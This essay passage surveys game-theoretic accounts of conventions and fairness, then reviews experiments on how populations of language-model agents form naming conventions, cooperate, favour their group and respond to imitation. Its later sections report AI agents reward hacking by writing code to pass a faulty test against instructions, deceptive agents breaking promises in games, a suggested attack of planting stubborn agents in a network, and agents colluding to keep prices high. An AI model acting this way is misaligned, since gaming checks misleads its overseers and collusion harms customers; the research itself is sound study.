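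The economist Kenneth Arrow raised a similar objection in 1978. He imagined that the members of a dominant racial group each decided, for their own reasons, to trade with a minority only on very unfavourable terms, and asked, "Are we to say that the results are just?" In the models, people who only copy what works can arrive at the same terms, so this could happen without prejudice and needn't be a rare coincidence.

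Nozick could answer yes. On a historical theory, nobody can tell whether a distribution is unjust only by looking at who has what, so calling the 7–3 division unjust because of the sizes of the shares assumes the theory is false. He also held that a choice between bad options is still voluntary if the people who limited the options acted within their rights. A Green who accepts 3 has no better option, but each Blue who demands 7 is only setting the terms on which they will deal.

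He could also question whether the model applies, because nobody owns the cake before the players agree, whereas his theory is mainly about property that already has an owner. The theory also requires people to correct past injustices, so it doesn't excuse inequalities that began with conquest or slavery.

The second reply has limited force, because people who own their land or their labour still have to agree on how to divide what they produce together. The first is consistent, but anyone who gives it must accept that a group can remain poorer for generations because of an accident, even though its members worked as hard as everyone else. O'Connor's argument exposes this consequence of Nozick's theory but doesn't refute the theory.

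Someone sympathetic to Nozick might instead say that it is wrong to demand more from people because of their group. The process would then be unjust. But this rule needs a justification, and the most obvious one is that such demands harm the Greens. A theory that appealed to that harm would no longer depend on history alone.

### Why stability is not enough

Showing which convention is most stable can't settle a dispute about which is just. As Barrett and colleagues note, Skyrms is trying to explain ethical intuitions, not to justify them. A 5–5 division between Blues and Greens is stable, but so is a 7–3 division in favour of either group. If stability made a convention just, each of these would be just wherever it prevailed, and Greens who objected to the prevailing division would always be wrong.

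Being the hardest convention to overturn doesn't justify a convention. In the stag hunt with a valuable hare, that convention is hunting hare, which leaves everyone worse off than hunting stag. In Young's model of landlords and tenants, it can be an unequal division if landlords see more past demands than tenants do, but what tenants deserve can't depend on how many past demands their landlords have seen.

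Stability still matters to anyone who wants to change a norm. People will gradually abandon a new arrangement if they can gain by departing from it, unless someone enforces it. Reformers therefore have a reason to choose arrangements that can last, but they can't tell from stability alone which of those is best.

In a population without groups, equal division benefits everyone, because each player gets half the cake instead of the average of a third that each gets in the mixture of modest and greedy players. This argument would be just as good if the equal split were harder to maintain. It doesn't apply to Blues and Greens, because 7–3 and 5–5 both use the whole cake and the Blues would lose by moving to 5–5. The case for 5–5 needs a moral principle from outside the model, such as that a person's share shouldn't depend on an arbitrary marker.

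## Do AI agents form conventions as the models predict?

The players in these models don't have to be people, so researchers have begun to run similar games with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Much of this work uses the naming game, in which two players each pick a name and do well if they pick the same one. Unlike the signals in Lewis's games, the names don't have to carry information about the world, so the game is closer to choosing which side of the road to drive on.

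### Twenty-four copies of one model

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) set up populations of 24 agents, all copies of the same language model. In each interaction, a program picked two agents at random and asked each to choose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt told each agent to maximise its own points and listed its last five interactions. It described a game with a single partner and didn't mention a population.

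Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama played the game. With each model, whole populations came to use one letter, although no agent could see what the population as a whole was doing. Groups of 200 also agreed, and this took about the same number of interactions per agent. Groups that could choose any letter of the alphabet agreed too.

With only two letters, a Llama 3.1 agent almost always repeated its letter if its first interaction was a match and switched to its partner's letter if it was a mismatch. These habits alone wouldn't lead to agreement, because when a Q-player meets an M-player and both switch, the number of Q-players stays the same.

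Agreement therefore depends on longer memories. Suppose agents pick whatever most of their last five partners picked. If 60% of choices are M, there is a 68% chance that at least three of an agent's last five partners chose M. M's share rises to 68%, and then to 81%, about as fast as the share of left-keeping drivers grew under the replicator rule. The language models don't follow this rule exactly, because they give extra weight to their latest interaction.

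### Why the same letter keeps winning

The letters in the naming game are interchangeable, like the two sides of the road, so if first choices are random, each letter should become the convention equally often. Flint Ashery and colleagues ran 40 populations of each language model in which agents could choose only Q or M.

| Model | First choices that were M | Populations that settled on M | Populations that settled on Q |
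|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 | 4 |
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 | 14 |

A fair coin tossed 40 times gives a split at least as uneven as Claude's about 8% of the time, so that result could be chance. The other three splits are far too uneven to be chance. The size of the bias also depends on the names. Llama 3 populations chose X over Y and Alice over Bob in all 40 runs, but F over J in only 24.

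Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias, because agents with empty memories showed no significant preference for either letter. The imbalance appears once agents have a history. For example, a Llama 3.1 agent that played M and then Q, and was mismatched both times, returns to M 85% of the time. One that played Q and then M, with the same two mismatches, returns to Q only 45% of the time. These rates would be equal if the letters made no difference. By the third interaction, M accounts for about 56% of choices, and its lead grows in later interactions.

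So single agents do have the bias, but it doesn't affect their first choice. Researchers could find it by testing how one agent responds to different histories. The bias doesn't seem to come only from the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, because a version of Llama 3.1 without that training also developed a preference between two names that it had initially chosen about equally often.

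### How many dissenters does it take?

Flint Ashery and colleagues also started populations in complete agreement and made some agents choose the other letter every time. The table shows how many of these committed agents it took to convert everyone else.

| Model | Population | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
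| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

In experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%, and theoretical models put it between 10% and 40%. If everyone who isn't committed follows the majority of their last five partners, the threshold in a large population is about 17%. For example, if 20% are committed, about 6% of the others will have met at least three of them in their last five interactions, and will switch. That raises the dissenting share to about 25%, so more people switch, and eventually everyone does. If fewer than about 17% are committed, the switching stalls and most of the population keeps the old name.

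Some language models fall above this figure and others below it, partly because of their biases. Comparisons between the models are rough because the Llama 3 agents remembered only three interactions and had a different time limit for conversion.

Llama 3.1 departs most from the human models because its populations switched from Q to M without any committed agents, even after starting in complete agreement on Q. An agent that departs from Q when everyone else uses it gets −50 points instead of 100, so Q is a Nash equilibrium, just as keeping left is. Replicator dynamics would keep the population at Q, and rare random experiments would take a long time to dislodge it. The Llama agents tried M often enough to dislodge Q almost immediately.

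### Are the models recalling what they have read?

Language models are trained on text that includes research on coordination games. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may simply be reproducing that research. They gave 14 models the rules of the game and asked each one, ten times, whether the game resembled anything in social science, what to do after a match and how play would end. Most of the models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Many also predicted that play would settle on one choice.

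An agent that recalls how such games usually go may behave like one that works out a convention afresh, so researchers can't tell the two apart by observing their choices. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the names would help, because an agent could still recognize the kind of game from its payoffs. A better test would use a game that no model could have read about, or a model whose training data the researchers controlled.

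Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, argue that the models identified the game as a different one. When asked whether the game involved one partner or a population, every model they tested answered "one partner" every time. The standard advice for a game with one partner is to keep using the first name that works. In a population, this would prevent agreement, because different pairs would settle on different names.

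They also point out that recall can't easily explain why M beats Q, or why Llama 3.1 abandons a convention that works. They chose this game partly because it has no correct answer to remember. In informal tests in early 2024, most models cited published research as the basis for their choices in the ultimatum game.

These last points are more convincing than their argument that a model following textbook advice would have ignored the committed minorities, because anyone who understands coordination games will switch if their partners keep choosing another name. General knowledge of these games may well help the agents agree, but it doesn't explain which name they agree on.

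The dispute matters most to researchers who want to use language models as stand-ins for people, and less for predicting what AI agents will do, since agents outside the laboratory will have learned from the same kind of text as those tested in it.

### Does history still matter?

Populations in the human models can reach different conventions because of different starting mixes of behaviour or early chance events. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) examined how much chance can still affect the outcome as a population of identical agents grows.

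An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five interactions can have 1,365 different memories. For each memory, Flint and colleagues measured how likely a model was to choose each word. They then simulated populations from these probabilities, which takes much less computation than running the model for every choice. They did this for four models and eleven pairs of words from a test for social bias, such as "man" and "woman".

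Barrie and Törnberg had also complained that the code for the original experiment made agents discard other names after a match, which made later matches on the same name more likely. The agents in these simulations had no such rule and remembered only their recent interactions, but nearly all the populations still agreed on a name.

Interaction could strengthen a preference that single agents already had, create a new one or reverse an old one. For example, a single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Single agents of four models had nearly the same initial preferences between "his" and "her", but GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 populations favoured "his", while Phi-4 and QwQ-32B populations favoured "her".

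The favoured word won more often as populations grew. GPT-4o populations choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63% of runs at the smallest of four sizes, then in 72%, 98% and 100% as the size increased. Above a threshold size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. The threshold ranged from two agents for Llama 3.1 with "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White".

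The replicator equation would lead us to expect this, since luck averages out in very large populations. Human populations can start with different mixes, but copies of a model with empty memories all start with the same one. Suppose every driver initially keeps left with a probability of 51%. Left-keepers then start as the majority in about 58% of populations of 100 (excluding ties), 98% of populations of 10,000 and virtually all populations of 100,000.

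History can still matter if a population already has a convention. Flint and colleagues found that in some cases both words were stable conventions, but large populations that started with empty memories never settled on the less favoured one. A population that already used that word could keep using it.

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, offers a formula for when bias takes over from luck. In Tanaka's model, one agent says a name, and a listener moves its own probabilities a fraction α of the way towards that name. If a slight bias raises the log-odds of saying one of two names by *h*, that name wins with a probability of roughly

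1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*Nh*/α))

where *N* is the number of agents. Suppose α is 0.2 and *h* is 0.01, so that an undecided agent says the favoured name 50.25% of the time. That name wins about 60% of the time among 8 agents, 98% of the time among 80 and virtually always among 800. GPT-4o agents choosing between "Dog" and "Cat" showed a similar pattern. Among 8 agents the winner varied from run to run, but among 800 it was consistently "Cat".

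Tanaka's agents received no reward for matching. They agreed because each used the others' choices as a guide to its own. Agreement in a small group may therefore come from a chance choice that spread, and in a large group from a slight bias that grew as agents followed one another, so neither kind of agreement shows that the group reasoned its way to an answer.

How quickly agents agree also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) studied populations of 50 to 150 agents that could start with any of 10,000 words. Higher temperatures slowed agreement among Llama 3.1 agents but sped it up among agents using Microsoft's phi3. At the lowest temperature, 150 phi3 agents accumulated more than 30 words each and still hadn't agreed after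 175,000 interactions.

### Who meets whom

In all these populations, any agent could meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) used the choice probabilities that Flint and colleagues had measured to simulate networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents with fixed partners. Agreement took up to twelve times as long when each agent had only four partners. But in 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network.

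The two exceptions, both for GPT-4o, don't show a larger role for history, because the outcome still became more predictable as the population grew. When everyone could meet everyone else, "she" beat "he" in 95% of populations of 1,000 and in all the larger ones. When each agent had only four partners, "he" won in 71% of populations of 1,000, 95% of populations of 10,000 and all populations of 100,000. The network therefore changed which word the model's habits favoured.

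In Centola and Baronchelli's experiment, by contrast, people arranged in a ring used different names in different places, and people on random networks with four partners each also failed to agree on a single name. However, people could propose any name, while the simulated agents had only two options. Passaro and colleagues also didn't test rings or grids, where local conventions survive most easily because neighbours share neighbours.

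Networks had a larger effect on how easily a minority could overturn a convention. On a network with a few very well-connected agents, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% when they had the best-connected positions, 16% when they had random positions and 35% when they had the least connected ones. The Huntsman at the centre of the stag-hunting group also had influence because of its well-connected position.

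This could be a practical weakness. Passaro and colleagues note that interactions on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, are very hierarchical. An attacker could change a convention on such a network by putting a few stubborn agents in the right places, without hacking any of the existing ones.

### Norm or shared disposition?

If every agent in a population does the same thing, they may be following a norm, or they may simply share a disposition from their training. Anagnou and Salge propose three tests to tell the difference:

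1. **Regularity.** Does behaviour become more uniform across the population?
2. **Social maintenance.** If agents can no longer affect anything the others care about, does the uniformity disappear?
3. **Multiple equilibria.** Do similar populations sometimes settle on different behaviours?

Some habits pass only the first test. In experiments, language models often abandon a correct answer after reading that several other participants gave the same wrong one. The other participants were only lines of text, so they couldn't react to anything the model did. Anagnou and Salge suggest that the model has picked up a habit of conformity that people enforced among themselves.

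Competition can produce behaviour that passes the first two tests but fails the third. For example, high-speed trading firms invest in faster connections because their rivals do, but this happens in every market with the same rules. The table shows how the tests apply to the main findings.

| Case | More uniform? | Depends on rewards or sanctions? | Different outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents choosing Q or M | Yes | Not tested | Yes |
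| 24 Llama 3.1 agents choosing Q or M | Yes | Not tested | Not in 40 runs |
| Very large simulated populations of one model | Usually | Not tested | No |
| 8 GPT-4o agents without rewards | Yes | No | Yes |
| One model reading others' wrong answers | Yes | No | Not tested |

Anagnou and Salge count the original naming game as a norm, though they think the collective bias makes it a weak case on the third test. They don't count the conventions of very large populations, because repeated runs produce the same word. By that standard, Llama 3.1's choice of M over Q already looks doubtful as a norm in a population of 24.

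Their verdict on the second test is also questionable. They count the naming game as passing because agents can affect each other's scores, but passing requires agreement to disappear when agents can't. Tanaka's experiment comes close to checking this, and its agents agreed without any rewards. The two experiments differ in other ways, and a model may act as if agreement mattered even when nobody has said so. Still, the scores may not be what sustains these conventions. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, argue that behaviour alone can't distinguish shared expectations from incentives or imitation, so they also ask agents what they expect others to do.

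History can have more influence on which convention forms when algorithms lack a language model's training. Anagnou and Salge cite simulations by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing algorithms learned by trial and error to keep prices high and punish undercutting with temporary price wars. The algorithms settled on different prices across 1,000 runs with identical settings.

Models of how people form conventions correctly predict that language-model agents can reach a convention without a coordinator, that a committed minority can overturn it, and that chance matters less in larger populations. But they wrongly treat interchangeable names as equally likely to become the convention. When all the agents are copies of one model, its training fixes how likely they are to make each choice after any given history. In a large population that starts without a convention, training may therefore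 determine the convention before any of the agents interact.

Developers who test only an agent's first choice could miss this. They could often predict the convention by measuring the agent's responses to many possible histories, as Flint and colleagues did. Predictions would be harder for a population of different models. Phi-4 agents tend towards "her" and GPT-4o agents towards "his", but experiments with copies of a single model can't show which word would become the convention in a mixed population.

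## Would imitation and competition among AI agents favour benign norms?

Whether a population of AI agents settles on honesty, restraint or fair shares matters much more than whether it settles on the letter M or the letter Q, which makes no difference to anyone. Some philosophers have hoped that machines could evolve good conduct, so that programmers would not have to write it in.

Peter Danielson developed the idea in *Artificial Morality* (1992), using small computer programs that played the Prisoner's Dilemma and could inspect each other before they moved. Programs that cooperated only with partners who would cooperate in return could do better than programs that always defected. One of the successful programs, however, exploited partners who cooperated unconditionally. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, in *Moral Machines* (2009), called approaches like Danielson's "bottom-up", because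 the designer lets a system learn or evolve acceptable behaviour instead of giving it moral rules to apply. They expected that builders would need to use explicit rules as well.

Evolution of this kind needs some process that makes successful behaviour more common. Users may switch to whatever assistant or instructions have worked well for their friends. Developers reward some behaviour in training and drop models that score badly. Agents that can read each other's work may copy one another. The measure of success differs in each case. A user may care about money saved, a training process rewards a high score, and an agent may copy another agent without knowing whether it gained anything.

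### When users copy whoever earned more

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates 512 people who each rely on an AI assistant. Each person uses one of three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and tells it to be either Collective or Selfish. The models wrote their strategies in advance, first in words and then as code, so the simulation didn't have to consult a model before every move.

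In each generation, the assistants played four games of 20 rounds in random groups. They could see how many others had cooperated, but not which ones. Each person then looked at one other person's winnings and sometimes copied that person's model and attitude. If the other person was ahead by *d*, on a scale from 0 to 1, the probability of copying was 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). With a gap of 0.1, the poorer person copies the richer one 52.5% of the time, and the richer copies the poorer 47.5% of the time. For small gaps, the difference between these probabilities is about *d*/2, so on average the population roughly follows the replicator equation.

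In the public goods game, each player can contribute one unit, and the group shares double the total equally. In the collective-risk game, everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes. In the third game, players harvest a shared resource that collapses if too many take too much. The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% at the lowest possible total payoff and 100% at the highest.

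| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Larger groups weaken the incentive to contribute to a public good. A player who contributes one unit gets half of it back in a group of four, but about 3% in a group of 64.

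Small groups also vary more in their makeup. Many Collective strategies stop contributing when too few others contribute. Suppose a group needs to be at least half Collective to sustain cooperation, and 30% of the population is Collective. About 35% of groups of four will reach that level by chance, but almost no groups of 64 will. If the groups that reach it earn much more than the rest, people have a reason to copy their Collective members. Willis and colleagues think this probably explains why Collective instructions survived better in small groups.

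Imitation also favoured the most damaging strategies. In the public goods game with groups of 64, 65% of users ended up with a Selfish GPT-5.4 Mini, although groups made up mostly of its Selfish strategies earned almost the lowest possible total. Selfish Gemini strategies did well even when they played only with each other, but just 16% of users ended up with them.

Larger groups still did worse when Willis and colleagues varied the number of games and the strength of imitation. But the strategies were fixed in advance, and the assistants could not communicate or punish particular players. The researchers present the results as a sign of risk, not a forecast.

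### Who people compare themselves with

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied a collective-risk game in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute to a pool over ten rounds. If the pool holds fewer than 120 units at the end, a catastrophe may destroy whatever the players have left.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 90%, five players contribute 20 units each, and the sixth contributes 18. The pool is two units short, so the five can expect to keep only 2 units each, while the sixth can expect to keep 2.2. If the sixth had contributed two more units, all six would have kept 20. Withholding them lowered its own expected payoff by almost 18 units but left it with more than the others, so anyone who compares it only with the other five will want to copy it. Spite can spread in very small groups for the same reason.

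Huynh and colleagues had five models play in mixed groups, then used the payoffs to calculate which model would spread by imitation. In a population of six that all play together, the model that contributed least did best. Groups then met the target in 47% of games at 90% risk, compared with 76% if the five models were equally common. In a population of 30 with random groups, a model that contributed exactly its fair share did best at moderate and high risk.

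A larger population helped here because imitators could compare players from failed groups with players from successful ones. In the simulations by Willis and colleagues, larger groups within the population did harm. But the benefit of a larger population depended on which models were competing, and it disappeared when payoffs had little influence on imitation. Huynh and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Celiktemel and others, in which selection between individuals turned AI agents' prompts towards defection, while selection between groups kept them prosocial.

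Cooperation has better prospects when agents deal with one partner at a time. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The strategies then competed in populations of 12. When the three types started in equal numbers, cooperative strategies won most often for 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt.

The results were worse when eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and one move in ten came out wrong. Aggressive strategies then took over in 52% to 77% of runs, depending on the model and prompt. They would have taken over in 67% of runs if payoffs had made no difference, so selection did little to help cooperation under these conditions.

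### Rules that make cooperation pay

Someone cheated by one partner can stop cooperating with that partner and keep cooperating with others, but a member of an anonymous group of 64 can't. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested rules that make it easier to cooperate only with those who cooperate in return.

Six models played four games in which self-interest leads to a poor outcome for everyone, including a Prisoner's Dilemma, a trust game and a public goods game for three. When they played only once and without extra rules, the newer models almost always defected. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Tewolde and colleagues then tried several additions:

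- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round.
- **Reputation:** players change partners every round but can see what their new partners did recently.
- **Mediation:** players can let a third party choose for them, according to a plan that everyone knows.
- **Contracts:** players can agree to make payments to each other that depend on what each of them does.

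The models themselves proposed the mediators' plans and the contracts, then voted on which to use. To test the effect of competition, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal numbers of the six models and ran the discrete replicator dynamics for 1,000 steps. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Rule | Equal mix of models | After replicator dynamics |
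|---|---|---|
| No extra rule | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partners' own actions only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with more history | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why the same dynamics can have opposite effects. Two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. Suppose a mediator cooperates on behalf of two players who both use it, but defects on behalf of a player whose partner doesn't. Alternatively, suppose everyone has accepted a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other player 2. If a share *x* of the population cooperates, or uses the mediator, and everyone else defects, the average payoffs are:

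| Rule | Cooperators or mediator users | Defectors |
|---|---|---|
| No extra rule | 2*x* | 1 + 2*x* |
| Mediation | 1 + *x* | 1 |
| Contract | 2 | 1 |

Without an extra rule, defectors always earn one unit more than cooperators, so selection eliminates cooperation; the contract reverses this gap. The mediator works like a secret handshake that nobody can fake. Against a defector, its users earn as much as another defector would, and they earn more when they meet each other. Universal defection is still a Nash equilibrium with the mediator, but it is no longer evolutionarily stable, and even a few users of the mediator can invade.

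Rules that sustain cooperation in theory don't always do so in practice. Tewolde and colleagues prove that reputation can sustain cooperation among rational players who have enough information about the past. But the AI models they tested cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record. Giving the models information about their partners' earlier partners reduced cooperation further.

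The experiments also involved at most three players at a time. A group of 64 would have to agree on a contract, and someone would have to enforce it. Willis and colleagues call for institutions of this general kind in large groups, but neither study shows that they would work there.

Agents might also be able to trust each other if they could read each other's strategies, as Danielson's programs did. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models wrote programs that could read their opponent's code before choosing a move. Agents instructed to deceive didn't do much better than their opponents. In a separate test, the best model correctly judged 88% of the time whether a program would keep cooperating with a partner who always cooperated. People can check such code more easily than the workings of a language model, but it helps only if the agent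 follows the program it has shown.

### Does talking help?

Agents can also make promises without a contract to enforce them. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), copies of Google's Gemma 3 played games under neutral, benevolent or deceptive instructions. One in ten of their intended actions came out reversed.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, messages helped honest agents. An agent could explain that a defection had been a mistake, and neutral pairs became more likely to cooperate again after both had defected. Deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, and their partners stopped cooperating with them. Tirapongprasert and colleagues then put the average payoffs into the replicator equation. Without messages, deceptive agents could sometimes take over. With messages, they died out, and benevolent agents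 usually took over.

Messages had the opposite effect in a game where four agents share an orchard. Each round, an agent either harvests apples or cleans up pollution. Cleaning earns the agent nothing, but it keeps the apples growing for everyone. The table shows the average payoff per round when one deceptive agent joined three benevolent ones.

| | Deceptive agent | Each benevolent agent |
|---|---|---|
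| Without messages | 3.76 | 2.14 |
| With messages | 7.13 | 1.38 |

The deceptive agent claimed to be cleaning in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested. The others cleaned more often when they could exchange messages, but they couldn't exclude the deceptive agent from the benefits. A lone benevolent agent among three deceptive ones also earned less than they did, so imitation of higher earners would favour deception whether deceptive agents were in the minority or the majority. Like contracts and mediators, talk helps cooperators only if they can withhold something from cheaters.

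Language models sometimes start a stag hunt in a better position than Rousseau's hunters. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) tested groups of agents from seven models. In the main version, the stag hunt succeeds if at least three of five agents join it. Each agent who joins then gets 4, while a hare is worth 2. If an agent expects the others to decide independently, it does better on average by hunting stag when each of them is more than about 39% likely to do so. That threshold is much lower than the 75% needed in the two-person game with a hare worth 3.

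Liu and colleagues then reversed some agents' choices, both in the public record and in the hunt itself, without telling the other agents. With one agent in five reversed, 97% of hunts succeeded. With four in five reversed, only 12% did, although the agents' original choices would have made 78% succeed. Most of the failures came from the reversals themselves rather than from agents becoming less willing to cooperate. Some models are less willing to begin with. In Tewolde and colleagues' version of the game, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often failed to choose stag.

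### Copying fairness and favouritism

Unfair conventions between groups could arise among AI agents too if they shared differently depending on visible labels. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, put agents into groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of another. Chen then tested how the agents would divide ten points if they could also keep some.

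A group label alone had a fairly small effect. Agents with a label but no history typically gave their own group about 2 points more than the other group. Going through the ten rounds widened this gap by 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models.

To find out why, Chen gave agents invented histories. In one, each group had favoured itself; in another, everyone had split points evenly; and in a third, the agent's own group had favoured the other group. The table shows how many more points some of the models then gave to their own group than to the other.

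| Model | Groups favoured themselves | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.2 | 1.2 | −8.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

Most of the models copied whatever custom they had seen. GPT-6 Astra, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 almost always split the points evenly when they played with copies of themselves, so they had no favouritism to copy. But Astra and Sonnet favoured their own group after reading that its members had done so. If they joined a population where favouritism was already the custom, they might well adopt it. Opus copied generosity towards the other group more readily than favouritism towards its own.

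This copying differs from the imitation behind the replicator equation because agents gained nothing by following the custom. A harmful custom could therefore spread even if it brought lower payoffs than the alternatives. Conformity can also support a better custom. When some members of a group had mistreated an agent, a public reprimand from the other members usually did more to restore the agent's attachment to the group than an apology or the return of the points.

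The stronger OpenAI models could also disregard a group's reputation. When a member of an agent's own group had been stingy and an outsider had been generous, 11 of the 15 models gave more to the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured their own group.

### Could AI agents make people fairer?

In mixed populations, people may copy AI agents or adapt to them. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) models this with an ultimatum game in which 100 people always make offers and another 100 always respond. Offers are either 50% or 10% of the money. People imitate successful members of their own population, including AI agents, whose strategies never change.

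AI responders that refuse low offers spread fairness more effectively than AI proposers that always make high ones. Refusals make low offers less profitable, while generous proposers give people no reason to become stricter about which offers they accept.

When people almost always copy whoever earns more, Song and colleagues find that about 58 AI responders are enough to establish fair offers. The payoffs give reason to be cautious about this number. If all 100 human responders accept low offers and 58 AI responders refuse them, a low offer earns a proposer 0.9 × 100/158 on average, or about 0.57, while a high offer earns 0.5. In that case, high offers become more profitable only with more than 80 AI responders. With fewer, the change to fair offers depends on rare random switches and may take a very long time.

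Song and colleagues also consider an AI proposer that can tell what each person will accept. It offers half to people who would refuse anything less and 10% to everyone else, which rewards people for being strict. In the model, fewer of these agents are needed to make high offers the norm. But an employer could use the same ability to find the lowest wage each applicant would take. Whether such an agent makes people fairer depends on whether they learn to refuse low offers, and someone who urgently needs a job may not be able to refuse.

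### Could cheating spread between agents?

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that could see each other's work. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. They could write correct code and fail that test, report the fault, or cheat against their instructions by writing code to pass the test.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated. The initial increase therefore came from the designer's instructions, not from working with other agents.

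After the first round, the record listed each teammate's submitted code, labelled accepted or rejected. A cheat that passed the tests therefore appeared to the whole team as accepted work. If agents copy accepted work, cheating can spread even though their instructions forbid it.

Designers could keep cheats out of the record, but someone would have to detect them first. Hiding the whole record would also stop agents from learning from each other's honest work.

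Large teams are especially exposed because they are likely to include someone who cheats first. If each agent independently has a 7% chance of cheating, a team of four has a 25% chance of containing at least one cheat, and a team of 16 has a 69% chance. At the 33% rate, the figures are 80% and more than 99%. A norm of honesty that would be stable if nobody experimented may not last long here.

### Where the comparison with evolution breaks down

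Multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change the path a population takes under the replicator equation, only how fast it moves. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, rescaled the payoffs for five language models playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. This substantially changed how often the models cooperated, often in opposite directions. The effect also depended on the language of the prompt.

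At the smallest scales, all five models cooperated more after being told "You are selfish" than after being told "You are cooperative". Behaviour measured with payoffs of 2 and 3 may therefore poorly predict what the same models would do with payments of $2,000 and $3,000. Selection could still favour agents that earn more, but researchers would have to measure the payoffs again under realistic conditions.

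AI agents are also less independent of each other than animals or people. Copies of one model with the same instructions tend to use the same strategy, so if they mostly meet each other, encounters are correlated. In Skyrms's formula, *e* is the degree of correlation. For a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the formula implies that cooperators earn 2*e* − 1 more than defectors, whatever their share of the population. Cooperation can spread if *e* is above one-half, as it might be inside a company that uses a single model. On an open market with many models, *e* could be much lower.

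Shared training also allows a population to change all at once. If one company's model runs 80% of the agents, a single update could move a population of hare hunters past the three-quarters threshold without the need for rare experiments, and another update could move it back. The stability of a norm among AI agents may therefore depend more on what a few developers do than on whether a small group of agents could invade.

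Developers can also choose the rules and the starting behaviour, which nobody could do for early human societies. They could train agents to begin with even splits, or require them to use enforceable contracts. But developers compete too, and if customers prefer assistants that win them more at other people's expense, a company that makes its assistant more restrained may lose customers, much as Collective users lost ground in large groups. A rule that binds every company avoids this problem if someone can enforce it.

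Cooperation between agents can harm people outside the game. Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents could use the mechanisms they tested to collude. Suppose two shops use AI agents to set prices, and "cooperating" means keeping prices high. A contract that fines either shop for undercutting the other would make high prices spread, just as contracts made cooperation spread in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The customers' losses would not slow this, because neither agent's payoff includes them.
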